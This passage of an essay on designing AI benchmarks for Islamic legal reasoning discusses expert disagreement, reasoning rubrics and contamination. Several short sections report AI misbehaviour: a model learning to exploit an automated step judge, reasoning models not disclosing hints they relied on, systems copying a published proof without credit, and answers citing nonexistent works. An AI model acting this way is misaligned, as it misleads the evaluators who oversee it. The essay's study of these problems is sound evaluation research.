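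Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether hard medical questions cause the disagreement. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

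Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine ambiguity made almost no difference. If this also holds for religious law, a test maker could increase expert agreement on new questions by stating the facts more fully, even where the law remains unclear.

The medical result may not transfer easily, because the physicians were marking criteria, not choosing a treatment. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response should mention both treatments. Two muftis could agree that an answer about bitcoin should mention the disagreement between seminaries, but give opposite marks to an answer that just says "permitted". The categories also explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

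Diagnosing a patient is closer to giving a verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time for atypia, a borderline category. In another study, pathologists who saw the same atypia slide twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. Borderline slides resemble new legal questions because an expert has to decide which of two familiar categories fits, although the slides themselves aren't new. These results are some evidence that agreement would also fall on questions such as whether a coin is wealth.

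*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, compared how two separate groups of physicians marked the same answers and found substantial but uneven agreement. Difficult cases often involved plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A grader of legal answers has a similar problem when an AI system permits a sale but leaves out a condition the grader considers obvious.

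In legal grading, agreement depends on what the graders mark. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated AI-written summaries of the legal issues in 20 court judgments. They gave identical ratings for all 28 issues on how well the summaries stated the outcome, but for only 18 (64.3 percent) on whether the issue had the right level of generality. Graders can check the outcome against the judgment, but the right level of generality is partly a matter of taste. The sample is small, and most ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes kappa unstable. The results still suggest that test makers should measure agreement separately for each thing graders mark.

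### The highest score a single verdict can earn

If experts disagree, even a perfect model cannot agree with all of them. Suppose 60 percent of qualified Hanafi muftis think a contract is valid and 40 percent think it is void. A test maker picks one of them at random to grade a model that must answer "valid" or "void". The model has a 60 percent chance of matching him if it answers "valid" and a 40 percent chance if it answers "void". Choosing between the answers at random gives a chance somewhere between the two, so no strategy can score above 60 percent on this question on average.

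If muftis split 60 to 40 on a question, two random muftis agree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent. A model that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a random mufti 60 percent of the time, eight points more, without being better at law. This may help explain why the AI judge in *IslamicLegalBench* agreed with each expert (0.78 and 0.84) more closely than the experts agreed with each other. The paper reports the average of 0.816 on invented content as "81.6%" agreement, but the figure is a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so raw agreement must have been higher.

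The highest possible score on a whole test is the average size of the majority. If half the questions are settled and all the muftis agree on them, but they split 60 to 40 on the other half, the highest possible score is 80 percent. A model that scores 75 percent is then 5 points below the maximum rather than 25.

Test makers usually have only two graders, so they rarely know the true split. They can still estimate a range for the ceiling from the rate *a* at which two random graders agree on yes-or-no verdicts. The ceiling lies between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

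| How often two graders agree | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 60% |
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The ceiling is highest when the muftis split in the same proportion on every question, and lowest when they agree completely on some questions and split evenly on the rest. For example, if they are unanimous on 30 percent of the questions and split evenly on the other 70 percent, two graders will agree on 30 + 35 = 65 percent of the questions, and a model can match a random grader on at most 65 percent.

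The ceiling applies only when a model has to match a randomly chosen expert. If the test maker always uses the same mufti, a model could score 100 percent by learning his views, and the test would measure agreement with him. The ceiling also disappears if an answer passes whenever at least one qualified mufti accepts it, but two contradictory answers can then both get full marks.

### Why newness is hard to separate from other causes

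A fair study has to define how new a question is without looking at how scholars ruled on it. Comparing settled questions with contested ones would be circular, because scholars agree more on settled questions by definition.

Old questions can also divide jurists, and new ones can leave them little to disagree about:

| Question | Age | Likely source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| How does an estate divide among thirty heirs? | Old | Arithmetic mistakes |
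| Should the Tamantit synagogue stand? | Old | How to read an agreed rule |
| May a bank use AI to set interest rates? | New | Almost none |
| May Muslims eat a burger grown from cells? | New | The question doesn't say where the cells came from |
| Is a bitcoin wealth? | New | The definition of wealth |

The eight Maliki jurists split five to three over the synagogue, which means that only 13 of the 28 possible pairs (46 percent) agreed. People consulted them because the matter was disputed, so this figure is weak evidence of how often Maliki jurists agree in general. New questions taken from the news have the same bias, because newspapers rarely cover the many new products that every mufti permits.

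The choice of graders can change the result even more. If a test maker recruits ten Hanafi muftis to rule on whether a coin is wealth, and each follows the seminary that trained him, the split in their answers depends on how many trained at Karachi (which says no) and how many at Zakariyya (which says yes).

| Graders from Karachi | Graders from Zakariyya | Pairs of graders who agree |
|---|---|---|
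| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 44% |

The question is equally new in all three rows. A test maker who recruited only Karachi graduates could report perfect agreement among Hanafi experts and miss a dispute that divides the school.

Graders who help design a test may also agree more than outsiders would, because they already know what its questions were meant to ask, while an outside mufti has only the wording. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about human rights, had two annotators who also wrote the questions. When they cross-checked 270 of each other's marks, they agreed on 81.9 percent, with a kappa of 0.80. That kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.73 in *IslamicLegalBench*.

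### A study that would isolate novelty

"New" can mean that a question involves unfamiliar technology, or that the school's books contain no ruling on it. A study could separate these by writing four versions of each case. The following versions concern agency, in which one person acts for another:

| | Ruling in the books | No ruling found in the books |
|---|---|---|
| Old objects | An agent buys a horse after his principal has died | An agent holds sealed orders that he may not open until a set date, and the principal dies before then |
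| New objects | An agent buys a car by telephone after his principal has died | A program buys digital tokens after its owner has died |

A jurist may well have ruled on sealed orders already, so the researchers would have to search the books for a ruling before using that version. The missing ruling is the more likely cause if agreement falls from the left column to the right, and the technology is the more likely cause if it falls from the top row to the bottom.

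The researchers would have to keep other causes of disagreement as equal as possible. Before the main study, a few muftis who will not take part in it would rate each version's difficulty and list any facts they would ask the parties for. The researchers would then add those facts and replace any version rated much harder than its counterparts.

Twelve Hanafi muftis from several seminaries would be enough for a first study. The researchers should choose them by their training and their record on settled questions, before anyone learns how they rule on new ones. Each mufti could see one version of each of the 40 topics, so that his answer to one version doesn't influence his answer to another. Three muftis from different seminaries would then answer each of the 160 versions.

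Each mufti would write down his own verdict and reasons before seeing any AI answer. The muftis could consult the school's books but would not receive a reference answer, even for the settled versions. They would mark the AI answers afterwards, so the researchers could tell disagreement about the law from disagreement about marking. The researchers would also ask each mufti whether he had already read or issued a fatwa on the case, since muftis who have read the same fatwa can agree without working out the answer afresh.

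Suppose two muftis agree 90 percent of the time when the books contain a ruling and 70 percent of the time when they do not. With 80 versions of each kind, the 95 percent margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about nine points. The study could detect a fall that large, but detecting a five-point fall would require several times as many topics.

A few months later, each mufti should answer some of the same questions again without seeing his earlier answers. If muftis repeat their own verdicts 80 percent of the time, two muftis with identical views would agree only about 80 percent of the time. HealthBench has no such check, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how much of the physicians' disagreement came from lasting differences of opinion and how much from inconsistency in each physician's own marking.

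## Can graders score the reasoning when they disagree on the ruling?

Two Hanafi muftis who disagree about whether bitcoin is wealth can still agree that an AI answer misquotes Ibn Abidin or ignores an obvious objection. On contested new questions, graders could therefore score the reasoning but not the ruling. They would check whether the cited sources exist, the proposed illa is defensible, the analogy holds, the answer addresses the main counter-arguments, and its stated level of certainty is justified.

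*IslamicLegalBench* scored only final answers. *Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* comes closer to grading the reasoning. It describes six kinds of failure, links each to a concept from Islamic jurisprudence, and derives evaluation criteria for each.

Leaving the verdict unscored has some support in Islamic legal theory. Komath (2024), in *Defeasible Reasoning in Islamic Legal Theory*, explains that most analogies are only plausible, so a jurist who relies on one must accept that the opposite view may also be legitimate. In Komath's example, the Prophet told companions who were travelling to pray the afternoon prayer only after they reached a certain tribe. When the time for prayer had nearly run out, some waited, while others prayed on the road because they took him to mean only that they should hurry. Komath writes that the Prophet told both groups they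 had understood him correctly.

### Four objections from the disputation manuals

Medieval jurists learned to test analogies by debating them. Manuals of disputation (*jadal*) taught students how to attack and defend an argument. Komath describes nine classes of objection to analogy, which jurists divided into more than fifty-five patterns, many with standard replies. Four of the classes are especially useful for grading.

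An opponent can deny a premise (*mumana'a*). Suppose a buyer has three days to return some goods and dies on the second day. Shafi'is argue that his heirs inherit the right to return them, just as they would inherit a mortgage. Hanafis deny that he had a right of this kind. They say he had only a choice that depended on his intention, which ended when he died. Shafi'is reply that the contract gave him a right, and that his intention was only the means of using it.

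An opponent can point out an inconsistency (*naqd*) by finding a case that has the proposed illa but not the ruling. If a man's only heirs were his grandfather and his brother, Abu Hanifa gave everything to the grandfather, because a father would exclude the brother and a grandfather is like a father in three ways. Both exclude a maternal half-brother, both receive a sixth of the estate in some situations, and both are called the "origin" in inheritance law. Al-Shafi'i answered that a son's daughter also excludes that half-brother and a grandmother also receives a sixth, though neither counts as a father. He added that a father who murders his son inherits nothing, so fatherhood alone isn't enough. Hanafis replied that the illa was all three resemblances together, and that nobody had found a case that had all three but not the ruling.

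A reversal (*qalb*) turns the analogy against the person who made it. Hanafis argued that a sale of unseen goods is binding because a marriage is binding even if the couple have never seen each other. Shafi'is answered that a couple cannot reserve the right to cancel their marriage within three days. If sales followed marriage, a buyer could not reserve that right either, but Hanafis agree that he can.

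Finally, an opponent can point to a relevant difference (*farq*) between the old case and the new one. For example, Islamic law gives a murder victim's relatives a right to retaliation, but this right does not extend to accidental killings, because the killer had no intent to kill. The opponent has to show that the difference matters to the ruling, since any two cases differ in some way.

In the manuals, an objection does not defeat an argument if the argument's defender has a good reply. Al-Ghazālī held that even silencing an opponent does not prove him wrong, because the opponent may have lacked some information. So a grader should not fail an answer just because he can think of an objection to it.

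Two graders may still mark the same analogy differently. Siddiqui (2019), in *Jadal and Qiyās in the Fifth/Eleventh Century*, translates two debates between al-Juwayni and al-Shirazi, the leading Shafi'i jurists of their day. One concerned a man who works out the direction of Mecca as best he can, prays, and then learns that he was wrong. Al-Juwayni held that he must pray again, just as someone who got the time of prayer wrong must. Al-Shirazi objected that direction matters less than time. A traveller may ignore the direction in voluntary prayers, and a soldier in battle may ignore it even in obligatory ones, but neither excuse extends to the time of prayer. Al-Juwayni replied that the two cases need to share only the reason for the ruling. Al-Shirazi answered that these differences show that the cases don't share that reason.

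The two men also disagreed about analogy in general. Al-Juwayni accepted analogies that rest only on a resemblance between two cases, while al-Shirazi rejected them. A grader who follows al-Shirazi would therefore fail some analogies that a grader who follows al-Juwayni would pass, although both are Shafi'is.

### A rubric and two opposite answers

The four objections, together with checks on sources and certainty, make a short rubric. Graders give each line 0, 1 or 2 points:

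| Line | What the grader checks |
|---|---|
| Sources | Do the cited texts exist, and do they support the claims? |
| Classification | Does the new case really have the feature the answer relies on? (premise) |
| Illa | Does the proposed illa hold in other cases that the school accepts? (inconsistency) |
| Analogy | Does a relevant difference separate the cases, or would the same analogy prove something the school rejects? (difference and reversal) |
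| Counter-arguments | Does the answer state the best objections and reply to them? |
| Certainty | Does the answer distinguish settled rules from disputed inferences? |

On the lines that require legal judgment, a grader gives 2 points if a competent jurist of the school could defend the step, even if the grader would not take it himself.

Suppose a model has to say whether the heirs of a Hanafi man may divide his bitcoin. One answer is yes, citing Ibn Abidin's statement that a thing becomes wealth when all people, or some of them, treat it as wealth, and noting that people buy and save bitcoin. It responds to the objection that people also buy and store wine, which a Muslim cannot validly sell, by arguing that wine is prohibited by a text and bitcoin is not. It calls its conclusion probable and mentions that Hanafi seminaries disagree. But it doesn't discuss whether an owner of bitcoin has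 anything to store except a number.

The other answer says no. It cites Ibn Abidin's requirement that people be able to store wealth until they need it, and argues that a ledger entry gives its owner neither a thing nor a claim on anyone. It includes the objection that a banknote gives no claim on any asset either, and the reply that the law makes creditors accept banknotes. It doesn't discuss Ibn Abidin's remark about how people treat a thing. It also wrongly says that the Hanafi school has settled the question.

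| Line | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 2 | 2 |
| Classification | 2 | 2 |
| Illa | 2 | 2 |
| Analogy | 2 | 2 |
| Counter-arguments | 1 | 1 |
| Certainty | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

If the "no" answer reported the disagreement between seminaries, both answers would get 11 points. If either answer invented a passage about digital coins and attributed it to a medieval manual, it would lose its points for sources. A grader wouldn't need an opinion on bitcoin to discover that the passage was fake.

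### Seven reasons for one prohibition

Jewish law on electricity presents the opposite problem, because authorities largely agree on the ruling but disagree about the reasoning. Jewish law forbids certain kinds of work on the Sabbath, such as kindling a fire, cooking or building. Broyde and Jachter (1991) report that nearly all authorities consider turning on an incandescent bulb a biblical violation. Most treat the glowing filament as fire, while others classify the act as cooking or as finishing a product.

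A fan produces no light and no intended heat, yet the consensus is that turning it on is also prohibited. Broyde and Jachter list seven reasons that authorities have given. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading posek in Jerusalem, objected to six of them:

| Reason | Argument for prohibition | Auerbach's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Creating something new | The sages banned giving clothes a new scent, and starting a current is similar | The ban covers only a few acts, and people start and stop currents all day |
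| Building | Closing a circuit makes a useless wire useful | It is like closing a door, which people make to open and shut |
| Finishing a product | An appliance is useless until current reaches it | Switching it on is neither permanent nor laborious |
| Sparks | A switch makes sparks, and the sages banned striking sparks | Nobody intends the sparks |
| Extra fuel | The power station burns more fuel | The effect is indirect, and someone else may switch off an appliance at the same moment |
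| Hot wires | Heating a wire is like cooking it | Nobody intends to soften the wire, and it returns to its original state |
| Tradition | Observant Jews have refrained from using electricity, with rabbinic approval | None; he thought Jews should normally follow the tradition |

*Electricity in Jewish Law* (2013) quotes another of Auerbach's arguments against the idea that a current is a new creation, which is that earlier authorities did not mention this prohibition when they discussed setting a clock. Most authorities side with Auerbach against the building argument proposed by Abraham Isaiah Karelitz, known as the Chazon Ish, though they still take Karelitz's view into account. *The Use of Electricity on Shabbat* (2025), a responsum, also rejects the building argument and compares flipping a switch to unfolding a chair.

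Auerbach concluded that electricity is permitted in principle when it doesn't cause a prohibited act such as cooking. But he didn't permit people to use it without great need, because he feared they would then turn on incandescent bulbs. He also thought they should accept the tradition, although he believed it rested on mistaken premises. In a survey of verdicts, he and Karelitz would count as agreeing about the fan.

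Suppose ten poskim all prohibit turning on a fan. Four give building as the reason, three give creating something new, and three give tradition. A test that scores only verdicts would show perfect agreement, even though only 12 of the 45 pairs of poskim (27 percent) agree on the reason.

The reason for a ruling matters when the facts change. Someone who prohibits the fan only because of sparks would allow a switch that makes none, and Broyde and Jachter note that such switches exist. Someone who prohibits it only because a power station burns fuel would allow a fan with a charged battery. The reason can also determine how serious the violation is. Building is a biblical prohibition, while the ban on creating something new is rabbinic, and poskim generally make exceptions to rabbinic prohibitions more readily, such as for a sick person.

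An AI answer of "prohibited, because the switch makes sparks" would get full marks for its verdict but lose points on the rubric for leaving out Auerbach's objection, and lose more if it presented sparks as the agreed reason. An answer could score well by explaining that authorities agree on the prohibition but not on the reason for it.

### A large rubric for moral reasoning

Researchers have tried this kind of grading in ethics. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, with at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each dilemma's list. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

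Two experts then judged which criteria AI answers met on 100 of the dilemmas. Their kappa was 0.75, about the same as in *IslamicLegalBench*. This shows that experts can agree on whether an answer meets a given criterion, but not that they would write the same criteria.

The researchers also tested whether the criteria favoured one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote good arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. An AI judge gave the two sets average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). With only 30 arguments on each side, the test could have missed a bias of a few points, but the result is still encouraging for grading opposite rulings on the same scale.

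Even the experts' good arguments scored little more than half of the maximum score of 1. They were about 500 words long, which is probably too short to meet 20 or more criteria. Length seems to have affected the AI models' scores too. Smaller models often did better than the largest one in their family, possibly because they wrote out more of their reasoning. The legal rubric reduces the effect of length by capping the points for counter-arguments at 2, however many the answer lists.

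The reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering met, on average, 81.1 percent of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 47.9 percent of those on weighing considerations against one another. (The paper's text gives 41.5 percent for the latter, which doesn't match the average of its table.) If models show the same weakness in law, they will cite relevant principles more reliably than they explain why one outweighs another.

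In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) attribute the low scores largely to the task and the rubrics. They asked models to write their own rubrics. Three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the content of the human rubrics, although their ordinary answers had scored only 68 to 72 percent. This seems weak evidence of good reasoning, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A long list of general considerations may cover most of a human rubric.

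Zhu and Lazar's criticism of the human rubrics is more useful to a test maker. They found that 44 percent broke *MoReBench*'s rule that rubrics should be general, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. A rubric's wording can therefore affect a score by more than the difference between two models. The rubrics written by models also contained many relevant considerations that the human ones lacked. A rubric for a contested legal question should leave room for good arguments that its author didn't foresee. The disputation manuals do this by describing kinds of objection rather than particular ones. Jurists on both sides should also try out the wording before anyone uses it.

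### Rewarding steps or results

AI developers have faced a similar choice in training between rewarding a model for its final answer (outcome supervision) and rewarding it for each step (process supervision). The best-known comparison is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. People labelled about 800,000 steps in AI solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. The researchers trained one model on these labels and another on final answers only, then used each to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78 percent of the test problems, compared with 72 percent for the model trained on final answers.

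Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so other researchers soon automated it. In one method, a computer completes a partial solution many times and counts how often it reaches the known answer. If it often does, the last step was probably good. But the Chinese company DeepSeek relied mainly on rewards for final answers when it trained R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Its researchers reported that steps were hard to define and to check for correctness, and that a model could learn to exploit an automated judge of steps. Other researchers have since used expert rubrics as rewards in subjects where final answers are hard to check.

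The 2023 result gives only limited support for grading legal derivations. Mathematicians agree on what makes a step valid, but al-Juwayni and al-Shirazi disagreed about what makes an analogy valid. The automated method cannot work on a contested question because it needs a known answer. The closest legal equivalent to a mathematical step is a citation, which a grader can check by opening the book.

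### When graders prefer their own verdict

A mufti who thinks bitcoin is not wealth may find every argument for dividing it a little weak, even if he is honest, because people generally examine arguments more critically when they dislike the conclusion. The *MoReBench* comparison of opposite conclusions doesn't address this worry, because it used an AI judge rather than experts who had taken a side.

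A test maker can hide the verdict better by showing the grader one step of the reasoning at a time than by just deleting the conclusion. Even without the conclusion, a grader who reads that a coin is wealth will easily guess the verdict. For example, he could judge whether a thing becomes wealth when some people treat it as wealth before he learns that the question is about bitcoin. He would then judge whether the principle fits bitcoin. He may still recognise the question, but he will already have judged the principle.

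The test maker can also measure the bias that remains. Suppose muftis on both sides mark the two bitcoin answers, after someone has corrected the false claim in the "no" answer:

| Graders | Average mark for "yes" | Average mark for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Muftis who think bitcoin is wealth | 11 | 9 |
| Muftis who think it is not | 9 | 11 |

Each group favours its own side by two points. If both groups had given 11 to "yes" and 9 to "no", the "yes" answer would probably be better argued. A test maker who recruited only one group could not tell whether the graders favoured their own side or one answer was better argued.

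### When the stated reasons did not produce the answer

A model may choose a verdict for one reason and write down another. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose their real reasons more often, but a test maker can't assume they do.

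*MoReBench* found only a moderate correlation (0.47) between models' scores for preliminary reasoning and their scores for final responses after correcting for length, and it could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Without the correction, the correlation was 0.21. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the reasoning produced the response, since a capable model could write both well.

The purpose of the grade determines how much it matters whether the model relies on the reasons it gives. A mufti who uses an AI answer as a draft can check the argument without knowing how the model arrived at it. Sherman Jackson suspects that human jurists, too, often settled on a ruling before they found the reasons. But a test maker who wants to predict the model's next answer needs to know whether the model relies on its stated reasons.

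One way to check the reasoning is to change a fact it depends on. If a model prohibits a fan because its switch makes sparks, the test maker can ask about the same fan with a sparkless switch. The model should now permit the fan or give another reason to prohibit it. The test maker should ask for all the model's reasons at the start, to keep it from inventing a new one each time. The test maker can also add a detail that should make no difference, such as a remark that the user hopes the answer will be "permitted". If the ruling changes and the stated reasoning doesn't mention the remark, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the ruling.

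### When good steps follow a poor classification

An answer can reason well from a bad description of the new case. Suppose a model's answer on cultivated meat wrongly describes the product as a steak cut from a living cow and then grown larger. The answer correctly cites the hadith on flesh cut from living animals, draws the right conclusion from it, discusses objections and states its certainty carefully. On the rubric it would get 0 for classification and could get 2 on every other line, for 10 out of 12. That is more than the "no" answer on bitcoin received, even though the argument does not apply to the actual product.

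A total score is misleading when all the other steps depend on one step. An answer should fail if it gets 0 for classification or if its main source does not exist, whatever its other marks. A biologist can check the description of how the company grows the meat, but whether a sample of cells counts as flesh is a legal question. On that question, the grader should accept any classification that a jurist of the school could defend.

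Before reading any answers, graders from both sides could list the classifications they consider defensible. If their lists match, they can mark the classification line without agreeing on the verdict. But a mufti trained at Karachi may think that no competent Hanafi could call a bitcoin wealth. He would give every "yes" answer 0 for classification, and every such answer would fail under the rule just described. If the two groups' classification marks differ widely, the test maker should report them separately rather than average them.

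## How can test questions be written that no authority has answered?

A model can get full marks for its reasoning by repeating a fatwa from its training data. Suppose that data includes a fatwa in which a mufti argues that bitcoin is wealth. When a test maker asks whether heirs can divide bitcoin, the model could copy the mufti's sources, analogy and replies to objections. A grader would see a sound derivation but learn little about how the model handles a question nobody has answered. Researchers call this contamination, meaning that a test question or its answer is in the model's training data.

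Mathematicians have caught AI systems copying in this way. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. One problem resembled another that its author had already solved in print, and three systems solved it by adapting his earlier proof. Several solutions copied his phrasing, in places line by line, and his invented terms and labels, without citing his paper. A referee who didn't know the paper could have mistaken the solutions for original work. Adapting an old argument takes some skill, and jurists do it whenever they extend a precedent of their school, but a grader still needs to know how much the model worked out and how much it copied.

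### Choosing obscure books and withholding questions

*IslamicLegalBench* takes two precautions against contamination. It uses 38 of the 60 law books surveyed, leaving out those that circulate widely online unless they were needed to compare the schools. It also publishes only 20 percent of its 718 test items and withholds the rest, about 574.

The choice of books probably gave limited protection. The 38 books include Malik's *Muwatta* and al-Shafi'i's *Umm*, two of the most famous works of Islamic law, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a model was never trained on a given text. Withholding items protects the questions better than the answers, because a model may have been trained on the book an answer comes from. The researchers also had to send the questions to AI companies to test their models, so secrecy depends partly on what those companies store.

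The test maker needs questions that no fatwa answers. Choosing obscure books doesn't help with new questions, because the relevant sources are recent fatwas, which muftis often put online so that many people will read them.

### Four sources of questions

| Source | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Questions newly sent to fatwa councils | Somebody needs the answer | Another mufti may have answered already, and the council soon will |
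| Technology newer than the model's training data | The model cannot have learned a fatwa on it in training | A new object may raise an old question |
| Invented cases | The test maker controls every fact | The case may be unrealistic, and some jurists may refuse to answer it |
| Known cases with one fact changed | The test maker can see whether the model notices the change | The school's old rule may still settle the case |

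Letters to religious councils are the most realistic source, but most are about settled matters. If 2 percent raise new questions, a test maker has to read 2,000 letters to find about 40. He should choose the letters at random, because hand-picked ones will favour topics already in the news. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) similarly tests models on a random sample of open conjectures by human mathematicians. But someone who writes to a council, unlike a mathematician, may need an answer this week. The council shouldn't delay its reply to protect a test, and the person may post the answer online.

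Test writers can also choose questions by date. RealMath, a mathematics test that Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof*, uses only questions posted after the tested models' training data ended. A test of religious law could do the same by asking about technologies that appeared after that date. The question would have to describe the technology, or the model might fail because it doesn't know what the technology does. A model with a search tool could still find a recent fatwa. Older rulings can also already answer a question about new technology, as when a bank uses AI to set interest rates.

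Test makers have the most control over the facts when they invent the case. They can decide that a man's trading program bought tokens for six hours after he died, and that nobody had told the seller about his death. But they may leave out a fact that a real petitioner would mention, and the graders may then disagree because they make different assumptions about it.

### Changing one fact

Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, is said to have taught with cases whose answers depend on one fact. *The Questions of Abū Hanīfa* (Hanif, 2020) retells a story about his student Abu Yusuf, who had left to start his own teaching circle. Abu Hanifa sent a man to ask Abu Yusuf about a bleacher who accepts a garment to bleach for one dirham, denies having it, and later returns it bleached. Does the owner owe the bleacher the dirham? Abu Yusuf answered yes, then no, and the man told him both times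 that he was wrong.

Abu Hanifa explained that the bleacher has earned his wage if he bleached the garment before usurping it, because he was working for its owner. If he bleached it afterwards, he was working for himself and has earned nothing.

A test maker could ask about both versions and give credit only to a model that gets both right. A model that had memorised "no wage" would get half of the single questions right but none of the pairs. But both versions are in the old books, so the pair tests settled law. To write a new question, the test maker has to change a fact that the old jurists had no reason to consider. Suppose a customer hires a man to restore a damaged photograph for $100. The man denies having it, restores it for himself, and then returns it.

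| Version | What the restorer receives | What the customer still has | Hanafi answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A printed photograph | No copy | No wage, by the rule about the bleacher |
| B | A digital photograph | No copy | Open, if nobody has ruled on it |
| C | A digital photograph | An identical copy | Open, if nobody has ruled on it |

Versions B and C differ only in whether the customer kept a copy. In Hanafi law, usurping something generally means taking it out of its owner's control. In version C, the customer could open her photograph whenever she liked, so a jurist could argue that the restorer usurped nothing, the contract continued and she owes him $100. Another jurist could reply that the bleacher lost his wage because he was working for himself, and that the restorer was too. The two would disagree about the illa, or legal cause, of the old ruling.

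Graders can use the pair without settling this disagreement. They can check whether the model's answer to version C discusses the copy and explains why it does or doesn't matter. A model that gives the same explanation for both versions, without mentioning the copy, has probably just repeated the rule about the bleacher.

Version B is included because A and C differ in two facts. Classical Hanafis require wealth to be a physical thing. A printed photograph meets that requirement, but a digital one may not. Without B, if a model answered A and C differently, the test maker could not tell whether it was responding to the copy or to the lack of physical form.

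### Searching for earlier rulings

Before calling a question unaddressed, test makers have to look for rulings on it. For a Hanafi question, they should search at least in Arabic, Urdu, Turkish and English. They should search under the old legal category as well as the new technology, because a mufti may have filed a ruling on trading programs under the law of agency without using the word "program".

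Many answers are never published. Seminaries reply to private letters, and Butt learned one seminary's stock answer on organ donation by training there. The test maker can therefore ask the fatwa departments of the main seminaries whether they have ever dealt with the case. It is safer to ask late in the process and only in general terms, because a detailed enquiry might prompt a mufti to answer the question.

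AI models can help check whether a question has already been answered. In the second batch of First Proof, the problem writers first tried their problems on several models, using a service that stored no data. The organisers dropped one problem because a model's response immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a search with a language model found a reference from which the answer quickly followed.

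Even experts miss earlier work in their own fields. The ten questions in the first round came from ten mathematicians, who had solved them but not published the solutions. For one question, the author's homepage already had a brief sketch of a proof, which a model cited as if it were a detailed proof. On another, a model found a better solution than the author's. When she searched for its main idea, she found it in an earlier paper. A test maker working across several languages will probably miss some rulings too.

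He can estimate how many by having two people search separately, a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose they look for rulings on a contested question. One finds 30, the other finds 24, and 20 are on both lists. The first searcher found 20 of the second searcher's 24 rulings, or five sixths. If he found the same share of all rulings, the total is 30 ÷ 5/6 = 36:

estimated total = (30 × 24) / 20 = 36

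Together they found 30 + 24 − 20 = 34 different rulings, which leaves about 2 that neither found. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 34 to about 39.

The calculation assumes that finding a ruling in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. If both people use the same websites, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If another 40 rulings exist only in private letters that neither person can see, the estimate will still be 36 when the true total is 76. The searchers also have to count a fatwa once even if ten websites have copied it.

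When a question looks unaddressed, both searchers have found nothing, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The test maker can instead measure how often each searcher misses rulings on a similar contested question. In the example, the first searcher missed one ruling in six and the second missed one in three, so they would both miss a given ruling about 6 percent of the time (1/6 × 1/3). If 100 candidate questions each had exactly one earlier ruling, about six would wrongly pass as unaddressed. The real number is probably higher, because a lone ruling on an obscure question is harder to find than one of 36 on a famous topic.

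### Checking answers without a reference answer

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, built a test from questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They began with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites. They filtered these by age, views and votes, leaving 33,916 questions, all at least two years old. AI models then removed questions that seemed easy, unclear or impossible to answer objectively, which left 7,685. Human reviewers chose the final 500, mostly on scientific and mathematical subjects.

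UQ replaces reference answers with validators, which are AI models that check an answer for reasons to reject it. A validator checks the facts and logic and judges whether the answer is correct as a whole. It also infers the question from the answer alone, to check whether the answer addresses what the person asked. The standard version repeats each check three times and rejects the answer if any check fails.

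Nie and colleagues tested their validators on 500 hard exam questions with known answers. The most precise validator rejected about three quarters of the correct answers, and only 40 percent of the answers it passed were correct.

The best model's answers passed validation on 15 percent of the unanswered questions. Across all models, 144 questions received an answer that passed. People with relevant expertise checked the answers to 91 of them and accepted 10, or 11 percent. Many of the wrong answers cited works that don't exist, which the validator had failed to detect. The ranking of the models also changed erratically from one validator to another, so a test maker can't rely on validators alone to determine which model is best. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may be better at both answering and checking.

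The second batch of First Proof used human referees instead. Thirty mathematicians refereed 39 AI solutions, at least two per solution, and found that at least one system had solved 7 of the 10 problems. They noticed that the systems often explained routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. Muftis should probably check for the same pattern in AI derivations, where the hardest step is often classifying the new case.

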